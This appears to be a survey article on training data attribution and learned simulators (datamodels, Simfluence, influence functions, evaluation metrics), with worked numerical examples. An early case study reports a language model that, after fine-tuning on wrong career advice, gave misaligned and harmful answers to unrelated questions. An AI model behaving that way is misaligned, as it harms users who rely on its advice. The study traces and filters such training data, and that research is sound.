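# Learned simulators for training data attribution: their designs, their costs and the questions they answer

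## What training data attribution asks and what a learned simulator is

Training data attribution (TDA) is the study of how a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on parts of its training data. People use it to find the documents behind a false or harmful answer, to clean and select data, and to work out what a rights holder's text contributed. Most methods compute a score for each training example from the internals of a finished model. To build a learned simulator, researchers instead train the model many times on different data, record the data and outcome of each run, and fit a second predictor to those records. This predictor estimates the outcome of training runs that nobody has carried out, and takes much less compute than running them.

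### One bad answer, several questions

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned an open language model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to careers. A second language model marked about 45% of the answers as misaligned. A developer who saw a misaligned answer would want to know which of the 5,900 examples caused it, and whether leaving them out would have prevented it.

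These are separate questions, and here they have rather different answers. Paulo and colleagues scored every example for its influence on the harmful behaviour, removed the highest-scoring fifth and retrained. The rate of misaligned answers fell to about 40%. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate, and removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%, so the scores identified examples that mattered more than others. But deleting the top fifth would still have left a developer with a badly misaligned model, presumably because training on the remaining examples produces much the same behaviour. In a further test, training on a random 5% of the data produced roughly the same rate as training on all of it.

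The word "attribution" covers at least five questions:

- Which training examples mattered most for this behaviour?
- What would the model do if a given group of examples had been absent?
- What would it do if it had met the same examples in another order, or some of them ten times over?
- How much of each source, such as web pages, code or encyclopaedia articles, should go into the training set?
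- What will a dataset that the model has never met do to it?

Ranking the examples is enough to answer only the question of which ones mattered. Answering the other questions on the list requires predicting the outcome of a counterfactual training run, meaning one that did not take place.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that "the influence of this example" is incomplete until one specifies the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the data, and the training process that turns the changed data into a model. They tested this on a classifier simple enough to allow exact answers, which ruled out approximation error. Removing an example and giving it extra weight still produced different rankings of the same examples, so two attribution methods can disagree even when both are correct.

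### Retraining as the reference answer

The training set is the collection of examples from which a model learns, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts it. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the words that follow. At each training step, the program takes a small group of examples, called the batch, and computes the gradient of their loss. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the shift. A random seed is the starting number for the program's random choices, which include the initial parameters and the order of the batches. An embedding is a list of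 numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have similar lists. Some simulators receive the content of examples as embeddings.

The oldest way to measure influence is leave-one-out retraining. One removes a single example $z$ from the training set $S$, trains again, and compares the loss $L$ on a test example $z'$:

$$\Delta(z, z') = L(z';\, \theta_{S \setminus z}) - L(z';\, \theta_S)$$

Here $\theta_S$ is the parameters after training on $S$, and $\theta_{S \setminus z}$ is the parameters after training on $S$ without $z$. A positive value means that including $z$ in training makes the model do better on $z'$.

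Training data attribution is about how a model would differ if its training data were different, so retraining on the changed data gives the reference answer. This holds whether the change is removing an example or a group, changing the order or adding a source. But retraining for every change takes too many runs. Paulo and colleagues ran each of their filtering experiments 12 times, with four initialisations and three data orders. Leave-one-out retraining with 12 runs per example would take 70,800 runs for one small dataset, and it would still not cover groups, since $n$ examples form $2^n$ subsets. As datasets grow, even a few retraining checks soon become impractical. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a harmful behaviour of OLMo 2 to its preference data, which consists of 378,341 pairs of answers with one of each pair marked as better. Filtering out the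 highest-ranked pairs and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%. But they examined only one behaviour thoroughly because every such test needed a full retraining on the preference data.

Why 12 runs and not one? Because Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, are right to insist that the same dataset can yield different models, depending on initialisation and batching. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the consequence as a sum. If $f$ is the real result of training on some dataset and $\hat f$ a prediction of it, then

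$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over random seeds. A better predictor can shrink the first term. It can do nothing about the variance, which has no cause in the data. This second term may be large. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained an image classifier on many subsets of its data and estimated that the seed contributed about 3.4 times as much variance to a typical result as the choice of subset did. For a language model on a sentence-pair task the ratio was only 0.19. Where the ratio is high, a single retraining mostly measures luck, and a usable reference answer is an average over several seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom propose an alternative, which is to hold all the randomness fixed and ask how one specific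 model would have turned out on other data.

Leave-one-out retraining has another weakness, which averaging does not fix. If the training set contains two copies of an example, deleting one is likely to change nothing, even when the two together matter a great deal. Retraining can still serve as a standard, since one could remove both copies at once.

### Two estimates from gradients

The two classic shortcuts require no retraining. In both formulas below, a positive score means that training on $z$ lowers the loss on the test example $z'$.

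TracIn is the method of Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Its starting point is simple bookkeeping: follow the loss on the test example through training, and credit each drop to the training example in use at that step. Since this would require choosing the test example before training begins, TracIn substitutes an estimate of each drop:

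$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t \, \nabla L(z';\, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z;\, \theta_t)$$

The sum runs over the steps $t$ that used $z$; $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $\theta_t$ the parameters at that step, and $\nabla$ the gradient. Two examples score highly together when the parameter shift that improves the model on one also improves it on the other. For instance, if a model has two parameters, the examples' gradients are (2, 1) and (1, −1), and the learning rate is 0.1, then one step on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ by an estimated 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1. When each step uses a batch of $b$ examples, each example's term is divided by $b$. The practical version sums over checkpoints, the snapshots of the parameters that developers save during training, instead of steps, and treats every example as if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint.

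Influence functions begin at the end of training instead. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took the idea from robust statistics and applied it to modern models. Suppose that $z$ counted very slightly more in the training loss, and that the parameters settled again at the new minimum. How far would the loss on $z'$ move? Up to a constant, the answer is

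$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla L(z';\, \theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z;\, \theta^*)$$

where $\theta^*$ denotes the final parameters and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The two gradients are the same kind of object as in TracIn, and the inverse Hessian corrects for the rest of the data. In directions where the other examples hold the parameters firmly in place, it shrinks the effect of $z$. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, it enlarges it. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in test loss from removing $z$. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front, because they report what extra weight on $z$ does to the loss; the sign here follows Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, who have removal in mind.

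For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that influence estimates closely matched the results of leave-one-out retraining. Large neural networks are harder because the derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption and that the standard fixes shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) lists several recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting data.

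The two formulas also estimate different quantities. In the exact experiments of Li and colleagues, the ranking from the inverse Hessian was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from a single gradient step, the building block of TracIn. Both formulas are additive, meaning that they treat the effect of a group of examples as the sum of its members' effects. This is convenient but wrong for redundant data. Suppose either of two examples alone would lower a loss by 0.5, and the second adds nothing once the model has learned from the first. Their joint effect is then 0.5, but adding their separate effects gives 1.0.

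### A predictor fitted to past runs

A learned simulator is a supervised learner, that is, a program that fits a function to pairs of inputs and known outputs. Its inputs are descriptions of training data, and its labels are the results of real training runs. Write $d_i$ for the data of run $i$ and $y_i$ for the measured result, for instance the final loss on one test question. Fitting the simulator means choosing, from some family of functions, the $\hat f$ that makes

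$$\sum_{i} \big(\hat f(d_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

small, usually with a penalty on large coefficients. The runs in this sum are the fitting runs. Afterwards one gives $\hat f$ the description of a training set that nobody has used and reads off a prediction. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, observe that a perfect simulator already exists, namely training itself, so a learned one is useful only if it is faster by orders of magnitude.

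Gradient methods such as TracIn and influence functions derive the effect of an example from the mathematics of optimisation. A simulator estimates it from effects observed in training runs, so it does not strictly need access to the model's parameters or gradients. It can predict any quantity recorded in those runs, including a benchmark score or a rate of misaligned answers, but the runs have to be carried out first.

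The first of five main choices in designing a simulator is its input. A datamodel, as defined in *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022), receives only the list of which examples from a fixed pool were in the training set, whereas Simfluence receives the curriculum, which is the full ordered sequence of batches. Other designs take the text of the examples as embeddings, or the share of the data that comes from each source. A simulator cannot respond to anything its input leaves out, so a datamodel makes the same prediction for two orderings of the same examples.

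The output may be the final loss on one test example, the loss after every training step (a loss trajectory), a benchmark result, or the frequency of some behaviour. Simulators also differ in functional form. An additive predictor has one coefficient per example, which also serves as an influence score, but it still has the problem with redundant data. More flexible forms can represent interactions, but they have more coefficients to estimate and make it harder to see what each example did.

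Labels can come from runs of the model in question or from runs of a proxy, a small model trained in its place because it takes less compute. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, fitted their simulator, AirRep, to runs of a half-billion-parameter model and applied it to models of up to seven billion parameters. Guu and colleagues also note that developers often retrain a model several times anyway and log the losses, so some of the labels may take almost no extra compute. They make an exception for pre-training large language models, where a single run can take months.

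Finally, the compute needed to fit a simulator is the number of fitting runs times the compute per run, and it varies widely. Guu and colleagues fitted each simulator on 20 runs, used two more to set the strength of the penalty on large coefficients, and drew the training data from pools of 100 to 1,536 examples. AirRep used 10,000 short fine-tuning runs. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) write in *TRAK* that accurate linear datamodels require tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. The number of runs also constrains the other design choices, since a richer input or a more flexible form generally needs more runs before the fit is trustworthy.

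### Measures of accuracy

A simulator predicts the results of training runs, so researchers can test it on real runs that were not used to fit it. Three measures recur in the literature.

For a simulator that predicts whole loss trajectories, Guu and colleagues use the mean squared error. With $m$ test examples and $T$ training steps, and with $L_t(z)$ and $\hat L_t(z)$ for the real and predicted loss on test example $z$ after step $t$,

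$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{mT} \sum_{z} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(L_t(z) - \hat L_t(z)\big)^2$$

Lower is better, and zero means a perfect match at every step. The number depends on the scale of the losses, so it is of little use for comparing results across tasks.

Their other measure, the final-step Spearman correlation, looks only at the end of the run and only at order. Spearman's correlation $\rho$ compares two rankings. If $d_j$ is the gap between the two ranks of item $j$, and there are $k$ items without ties, then

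$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{k(k^2 - 1)}$$

which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the final-step version the items are test examples: within a single run, one ranks them by real final loss and by predicted final loss. A high value may partly reflect test examples that are hard in every run, whatever the data.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) applies the same correlation to subsets of the training set. For a fixed test example, one trains a model on each of many random subsets, then ranks the subsets by real result and by predicted result. The LDS is the correlation $\rho$ between the two rankings, averaged over test examples. Park and colleagues introduced it for attribution methods in general, and Vary and colleagues describe it as the standard metric. It comes closer to the counterfactual question than the final-step correlation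 does, because only the training data varies within each ranking (and the seed, unless one averages it out).

In a small invented case, the training set has four examples, A to D, and each subset contains two of them. An additive predictor estimates that A changes the loss on test question 1 by −0.60, B by −0.35, C by −0.10 and D by +0.20. For question 2, the estimates are +0.10 for A, −0.20 for B, −0.50 for C and −0.05 for D. The prediction for each subset is the sum of its two members' estimates, and rank 1 is the lowest loss.

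| Subset | Question 1: predicted change (rank) | Question 1: real loss (rank) | Question 2: predicted change (rank) | Question 2: real loss (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.95 (1) | 1.1 (1) | −0.10 (4) | 1.2 (4) |
| A, C | −0.70 (2) | 1.4 (3) | −0.40 (3) | 1.3 (5) |
| B, C | −0.45 (3) | 1.2 (2) | −0.70 (1) | 0.9 (2) |
| A, D | −0.40 (4) | 1.5 (4) | +0.05 (5) | 1.0 (3) |
| C, D | +0.10 (5) | 1.9 (5) | −0.55 (2) | 0.8 (1) |

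On question 1, two subsets are each off by one rank, so the squared gaps add up to 2 and $\rho$ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. On question 2, the squared gaps are 0, 4, 1, 4 and 1, so $\rho$ = 1 − (6 × 10)/(5 × 24) = 0.5. The LDS is the average of the two correlations, 0.7. Real evaluations need far more than five subsets; Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500 trained models.

Papers differ in how they scale the LDS and in what they rank to compute it, which can mislead a reader who compares them. Sun and colleagues multiply the LDS by 100, so their reported average of 26.23 for AirRep is a correlation of 0.2623, and the invented predictor above would score 70 on their scale. They also rank the simulator's direct prediction for the whole subset, whereas the definition in Park and colleagues uses sums of individual scores, as in the table. The two methods give the same result for an additive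 predictor but can differ widely for others. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a non-additive predictor whose direct predictions had a correlation of 0.738 with the real results, while the sums of its individual scores had a correlation of 0.386.

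## Predicting behaviour from which examples were included

The datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues take as input only the list of examples that a run trained on. Each datamodel is a weighted sum with one weight per example, a form that most later work has kept. For small image classifiers, the sum predicts average results closely, even though it ignores the long chain of training steps, each of which depends on the last. Many of its failures follow from its form.

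### Fitting a datamodel

The procedure needs a fixed pool of $n$ training examples, a fixed way of training, and one target, say a test photograph of a cat. It then runs as follows:

1. Draw a random subset that contains a set fraction $\alpha$ of the pool.
2. Train a model from scratch on that subset.
3. Record the model's output on the target.
4. Repeat many times, keeping some runs aside for choosing settings and for testing.
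5. Fit a linear function that predicts the output from the subset.

The function's input is the membership vector $u$, which has an entry of 1 for each pool example in the subset and 0 for each one left out. With a pool of five, the subset made up of the first, third and fourth examples is (1, 0, 1, 1, 0). The prediction is

$$\hat f(u) = \theta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \theta_j u_j$$

where $\theta_0$ is a constant and $\theta_j$ is the weight of example $j$. If run $i$ of $R$ fitting runs had membership vector $u_i$ and output $y_i$, the fit chooses the $\theta$ that minimises

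$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\big(\hat f(u_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{n} |\theta_j|$$

The last term is an L1 penalty on the absolute size of every weight, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Each target needs its own weights but not its own training runs, since one can test every trained model on any number of targets.

Three choices in this recipe need defending: the output to record, the penalty and the subset fraction.

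For the output, Ilyas and colleagues record a classifier's correct-class margin on the target rather than just whether it got the target right. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. If the cat photograph scores 4.1 for "cat" and 2.6 for "dog", with every other class lower, the margin is 1.5. A negative margin means the classifier got the answer wrong.

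Recording only whether a model classifies an image correctly discards information. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, all the trained models were right or all were wrong on over 30% of the test images, so there was no variation to fit for those images. Least-squares regression also works best when the noise around the prediction is roughly normal. Ilyas and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks on one subset and tested whether the outputs for each image followed a normal distribution. The margin passed this test, but correctness, the probability of the correct class and the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) failed it for almost every image. They present the test as a heuristic, since passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good fit.

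*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) offers a deeper reason. Suppose a network recognises the target only if it has seen enough related images, so that the probability of the correct label follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the share of those images present. When most are present, the probability is close to 1 and removing any single image barely changes it, but removing many brings it down to nearly 0. The effect of removing the group is then far larger than the sum of the individual effects. But the logarithm of the odds of the correct label, which is closely related to the margin, is exactly linear in the share. A weighted sum can therefore predict the log-odds exactly even when it predicts the probability badly.

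The pool in the CIFAR-10 study has 50,000 images, and presumably only a few of them matter much for any one target. The L1 penalty builds this expectation into the regression. Saunshi and colleagues show that, given unlimited runs, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. Without it, the regression fits the noise in its own runs. An unpenalised fit to 300,000 models made worse predictions for new subsets than a well-penalised fit to 10,000. However, the penalty may also remove from the weights a real effect that is spread thinly over thousands of examples.

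Ilyas and colleagues also measured how much the margin and the penalised regression each contributed. They began with a cruder estimator, the average output of runs with an example minus the average output of runs without it. With 100,000 models and right-or-wrong outputs, its predictions had a mean rank correlation of 0.053 with the real outputs. Switching to margins raised this to 0.213, and switching to penalised regression raised it to 0.320.

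**The subset fraction.** The best fraction of the pool to include in each subset depends on how many training images affect the prediction. Suppose the target is a photograph of a plane against a blue sky, and the pool has hundreds of similar ones. If every subset contains 90% of the pool, every model sees plenty of blue-sky planes and the margin hardly varies. The fit then gives each of them a weight near zero, though together they matter a great deal. Smaller subsets reveal the group's effect because they sometimes leave out most of it. But if an unusual image depends on only three or four training images, small subsets usually omit them, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the other missing images. In a simulation with groups of known size, Ilyas and colleagues found that low fractions worked better for large groups and high fractions for small ones. Small subsets also produce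 weaker models; the CIFAR-10 classifier in their study was right 93% of the time when trained on the full pool, 90% on half of it and 72% on a tenth. They fitted datamodels at several fractions and found no single best one.

### The CIFAR-10 study

The main experiment used half-size subsets. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 copies of ResNet-9, a small image classifier, each on 25,000 of the 50,000 training images, at 17 seconds a copy. From these runs they fitted a datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images, and for each training image as well. (When the target is itself in the pool, the fit uses only the runs that left it out.)

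They then drew new subsets, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged the margins. The correlation between these averages and the predictions was above 0.99. Pooling all the targets raises this figure, because some photographs are easy whatever the subset, but plots of three individual targets also show the linear relation. The 0.320 quoted above comes from a much harsher test, which ranks subsets separately for each target, uses fewer fitting runs and presumably compares predictions against single noisy runs instead of averages.

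New subsets of the same size are also the easiest case for a datamodel. Someone investigating a model wants to know what happens when a chosen group of examples is removed from the full training set, and the random halves used to fit a datamodel include no cases like that. Ilyas and colleagues tested this harder case in two ways.

One test looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes the classifier get a given test image wrong on average. Searching all subsets is infeasible, but with a linear datamodel the best candidate set of size $k$ is the $k$ images with the largest weights. For each of 300 random test images, the top 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280 training images were removed, and 20 networks were retrained each time to estimate how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. That estimate was then raised by a fifth for safety. For about half of the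 test images, removing fewer than 200 training images was enough, or 0.4% of the pool (the detailed results section gives 250 or fewer). For a fifth of them, fewer than 40 sufficed. The best rival method, from a group that included influence functions and TracIn, needed over 600 to flip the same share.

This result does not depend on the linear form being correct, because the datamodel only selects which images to remove. Retraining without those images flipped the prediction for 92% of the 300. The figures are upper bounds on the number of removals needed, because a smaller set may exist that the weights did not identify. Mislabelling has a larger effect than removal. For half of the test images, giving 35 chosen training images the same wrong label was enough to flip the prediction.

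The other test checked whether datamodels predict the size of an effect. Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen by five different rules, and compared the actual change in margin with the sum of the removed images' weights. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite photographs, again pooled over targets and group sizes. They then looked for cases where the predictions failed. Removing up to 2,560 images with zero weight changed almost nothing, as predicted. Removing up to a fifth of the whole pool gave more scattered results, but the correlation stayed high. The correlation also persisted, though somewhat weaker, when they retrained with a different network architecture.

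Ilyas and colleagues also used the weights to find train-test leakage in the dataset. The training images with the largest weights for a test image usually look like it, and some are so similar that they must show the same object. The researchers showed each test image, next to its highest-weighted training images, to nine crowd workers. For roughly 10% of the test set, more than half of the workers judged that a training image came from the same scene. A classifier's score on those test images therefore partly measures memorization.

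### Later uses

A datamodel's weights show how a training procedure uses its data, so two procedures with the same pool of training examples can be compared weight by weight. In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) fit datamodels under both procedures and, for each test image, subtract the part of one weight vector that lies along the other. They then look for directions in the remainder that many test images share. A person inspects the images that line up with such a direction, guesses what feature they have in common, and tests the guess by adding that feature to other images. In a comparison of training with and without data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping training images), the method found a group of images of spiders on webs. Pasting a web onto random images raised the confidence in "spider" by 15% on average for networks trained with augmentation and by 1% for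 those trained without, even though augmentation had improved overall accuracy.

Unlearning uses the counterfactual predictions more directly. It aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, the forget set, without retraining from scratch. Many methods raise the model's loss on those examples, but Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attribute-to-Delete* that nobody knows how far to raise it. The correct stopping point is the output a retrained model would have, which differs from example to example. A datamodel lets one estimate that output by subtracting the weights of the forget set from the current output. If the current margin on an image is 2.0 and those weights add up to 1.4, the target margin is 0.6. Georgiev and colleagues compute these targets for the forget set and a sample of the remaining data, then fine-tune the model to match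 them.

On two image datasets, this method came close to full retraining and beat the earlier gradient-based methods, which often did worse than leaving the model unchanged. Fine-tuning towards outputs from retrained models took less than 5% of the compute of full retraining, and using the datamodel's estimates instead worked nearly as well. The comparison excludes the fitting runs because one set of datamodels can serve many deletion requests. That is reasonable for a company with a steady stream of requests, but it understates the compute needed by anyone with only one. As the number of fitting runs increased from 1,000 to 40,000, the datamodels' accuracy, measured by LDS, kept rising while the quality of unlearning levelled off.

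Dataset selection uses the predictor in reverse, to find data that should produce a desired result. With additive weights the search is trivial, since the best predicted dataset of a given size consists of the examples with the most favourable weights. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) used DsDm, a method of this kind, to choose pre-training data for a language model with 760 million parameters. They computed the datamodels on proxy models with as few as 125 million parameters. The selected data gave much better results than random data on two language benchmarks at every proxy size, and the gain did not shrink until the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. At this scale nobody fits the weights by regression on retrained models. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated them from gradients with TRAK, so their result is stronger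 evidence for the additive form than for learning the weights from retrained models.

### Where adding up fails

If we pick the examples with the best individual weights, many of them may be near-copies of each other. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) identifies this problem in additive scores generally, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that individually influential examples need not form the best subset. A case with two examples shows how the regression treats near-copies.

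Suppose training examples A and B are interchangeable. The model's output on the target is 0 if it trains on neither and 1 if it trains on either or both. If all four subsets are equally common in the fitting runs, with no noise and no penalty, the least-squares fit has an intercept of 0.25 and a weight of 0.5 for each example.

| Training data | True output | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
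| A only | 1 | 0.75 |
| B only | 1 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 1 | 1.25 |

Every prediction is off by 0.25, and no other choice of weights has a smaller total squared error, so more fitting runs would not help. If we start with both examples and remove one, the datamodel predicts a drop of 0.5, but the true drop is 0. If we remove both, it correctly predicts a drop of 1.

The weight of 0.5 is an average. Adding A raises the output by 1 when B is absent and by 0 when B is present, and each happens half the time. Saunshi and colleagues prove that when examples enter the subset independently, each example's weight in the best unpenalised linear fit is its average effect over random subsets, and the remaining error comes entirely from interactions. This average depends on the subset fraction. If each example has a 90% chance of inclusion, B is absent only a tenth of the time and A's weight falls to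 0.1. The fit then predicts a drop of 0.1 from removing one example, close to the true drop of 0, but it predicts a drop of only 0.2 from removing both, when the true drop is 1.

The same fit also hides the opposite kind of interaction. If C and D are complementary, the output is 1 only when both are present, as when a question requires two facts from two documents. The least-squares weights are again 0.5 and 0.5, and only the intercept changes, to −0.25. With both present, removing either one now lowers the output by 1. The weights alone therefore cannot distinguish a pair that needs both members from a pair that needs only one.

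This matters more for some test images than for others. In an image-classification experiment, Saunshi and colleagues estimated the interaction error for 1,000 test images. The error was below a tenth of the average squared margin for almost half of them, and the linear fit was worst for images near the boundary between two classes. Predictions for those images are the easiest to flip, so an investigator may well care about them most.

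One remedy is to give the predictor terms for combinations of examples. For A and B the exact function is $u_A + u_B - u_A u_B$, where the last term corrects for redundancy. But a pool of 50,000 examples has about 1.25 billion pairs, so including every term is impractical and the predictor needs a more compact form. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits gradient-boosted trees, a sum of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and then extracts the strongest interactions. On CIFAR-10, it found both redundant and complementary groups of training images.

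*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* instead builds the predictor from products. The function for A and B equals $1 - (1-u_A)(1-u_B)$, and a redundant group of any size needs only one such product, with one factor per member. A single product can therefore describe an interaction among many examples without a separate coefficient for every pair and triple. On a reasoning task with 24 groups of training data, built to contain strong interactions, these predictors did better with 512 fitting runs than linear, polynomial and kernel datamodels did with 1,024. On a more ordinary task, fine-tuning a model on facts, they explained 0.668 of the variance on new subsets, compared with 0.579 for the linear datamodel, so the linear form already captured most of what the better predictor could explain. These experiments remove whole groups of data rather than single examples, which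 helps by keeping the number of inputs small.

### What the membership vector leaves out

A more flexible function of the same input does not remove the limits of that input. A datamodel cannot predict the effect of adding an example from outside the pool, however closely it resembles one inside, because the new example has no entry in the vector. The vector also omits the content of the examples in the pool. Two identical photographs are two unrelated positions, and the predictor can learn that they have the same effect only from the fitting runs. Each entry is 0 or 1, so a run that used an example ten times has the same vector as a run that used it once.

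A datamodel describes the average behaviour of a training procedure. Every fitting run starts from new random parameters, so the datamodel approximates the procedure's average output on a given subset. A developer who wants to know why one deployed model misreads one photograph is asking about that particular model instead. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a perfect predictor for individual models, averaged over many seeds, would give the right answer for the procedure, but a perfect predictor for the procedure can still be wrong about every individual model.

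The order of the examples also changes from run to run, but the membership vector does not record it, so the regression treats any effect of order as noise.

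## Predicting the loss curve from the order of training examples

A developer deciding whether to train a model on the easy examples first, or on one example ten times, needs a predictor whose input records order and repetition. Simfluence (Guu et al.) takes the curriculum as a list of batches $c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_T$, along with $L_0$, the loss on one test example before training. It predicts how that loss changes during training.

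Order should matter most when a model sees each example only once, as large language models often do in pre-training. Suppose an early batch contains a text about quantum computing. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that if many similar texts follow, the model can learn the same material again from them, and the early text then contributes less to the final model. The early text keeps more of its influence if few similar texts follow. Influence functions depend only on the final parameters, so they give two identical examples the same score regardless of when each appeared in training.

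### One equation for every step

Simfluence models the loss as a Markov process, in which the next value depends only on the current value and the current batch:

$$L_t = \alpha(c_t)\,L_{t-1} + \beta(c_t), \qquad \alpha(c_t) = \sum_{i \in c_t} A_i, \qquad \beta(c_t) = \sum_{i \in c_t} B_i$$

Each training example $i$ has two coefficients, a multiplicative influence $A_i$ and an additive influence $B_i$. If a batch has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = -2.1$, a loss of 10 becomes 0.5 × 10 − 2.1 = 2.9. The simulator starts from $L_0$, applies the equation to the first batch, uses the result as the starting loss for the second, and so on. The whole run takes milliseconds to simulate. Each test example needs its own fit, as with datamodels, and each fit has $2n$ coefficients for a pool of $n$ training examples.

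With a batch size of one, the equation makes the loss after a step a linear function of the loss before it. An example with $A$ between 0 and 1 then moves the loss part of the way towards a level specific to that example, $B/(1-A)$. With $A = 0.5$ and $B = 1$, this level is 2, so the example lowers a loss of 4 to 3 and leaves a loss of 2 unchanged. This seems a reasonable first description of learning, since a useful example helps much more when the model is bad at the target than when it is already good at it.

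Applying the equation repeatedly gives the final loss in one formula:

$$L_T = L_0 \prod_{t=1}^{T} \alpha(c_t) \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta(c_t) \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} \alpha(c_s)$$

Every later batch multiplies what an earlier batch added. When the factors are below 1, early contributions fade. Wang and colleagues work with a gradient formula of the same shape. It estimates how much the final loss on $z'$ would change if one removed example $z$ from step $t$ and kept the rest of the run:

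$$\eta_t \,\nabla L(z';\theta_T)^{\top} \Big[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\Big] \nabla L(z;\theta_t)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch $k$. The matrix $I - \eta_k H_k$ has the same role as $\alpha$, but it can shrink the effect of $z$ in some directions of parameter space and leave it unchanged in others. Simfluence uses a single number per batch, so it shrinks the whole effect by the same factor.

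Wang and colleagues applied an efficient version of this formula to a language model with 410 million parameters. They found that the average influence of a batch was large very briefly at the start, small for a long stretch, and then grew towards the end. Fading can explain the late rise. The early peak is harder to reproduce with Simfluence, because an example's coefficients stay the same throughout the run.

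### Fitting the coefficients

Guu and colleagues fit the coefficients by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on squared coefficients. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{t} \big(L_t - \alpha(c_t)\,L_{t-1} - \beta(c_t)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(A_i^2 + B_i^2\big)$$

over all the recorded steps of the fitting runs. Each step supplies one equation. If a batch consists of examples 3 and 7, and the loss goes from 2.4 to 2.1, the equation is $2.4(A_3 + A_7) + B_3 + B_7 = 2.1$. All the unknowns enter linearly, so there is an exact solution and no need for iterative training. The fit uses the real loss before each step, but a simulation has to use its own previous prediction. An error at one step is therefore multiplied by $\alpha$ at the next, and it dies away if the factors are below 1 and grows if they are above.

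Finding $A_i$ and $B_i$ for all $n$ examples takes at least $2n$ steps. At a batch size of one, each step on example $i$ gives a point that pairs the loss before the step with the loss after it, and $A_i$ and $B_i$ define the line through these points. Fitting the line requires two points with different starting losses, so each example needs two steps. Larger batches mix the unknowns together, but there are still $2n$ of them, so finding them still takes at least $2n$ equations. The batches also have to vary, because if two examples always appear together, no number of steps can separate their effects. Guu and colleagues prove that $2n$ steps can be enough, using a specially built curriculum. It splits the pool into groups one larger than the batch, trains on each group with a different member left out each time, and then repeats the whole sequence.

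Real losses are noisy, so a usable fit needs more steps than there are unknowns. Guu and colleagues write that $20n$ to $60n$ steps were more than sufficient, but this figure seems to count every appearance of an example as a step. Their shorter runs used 64 examples, four passes and batches of four, so each took 64 steps. Twenty such runs over a pool of 100 examples take 1,280 steps, or about $13n$. For their largest task the same calculation gives $5n$, which is only two and a half equations per unknown.

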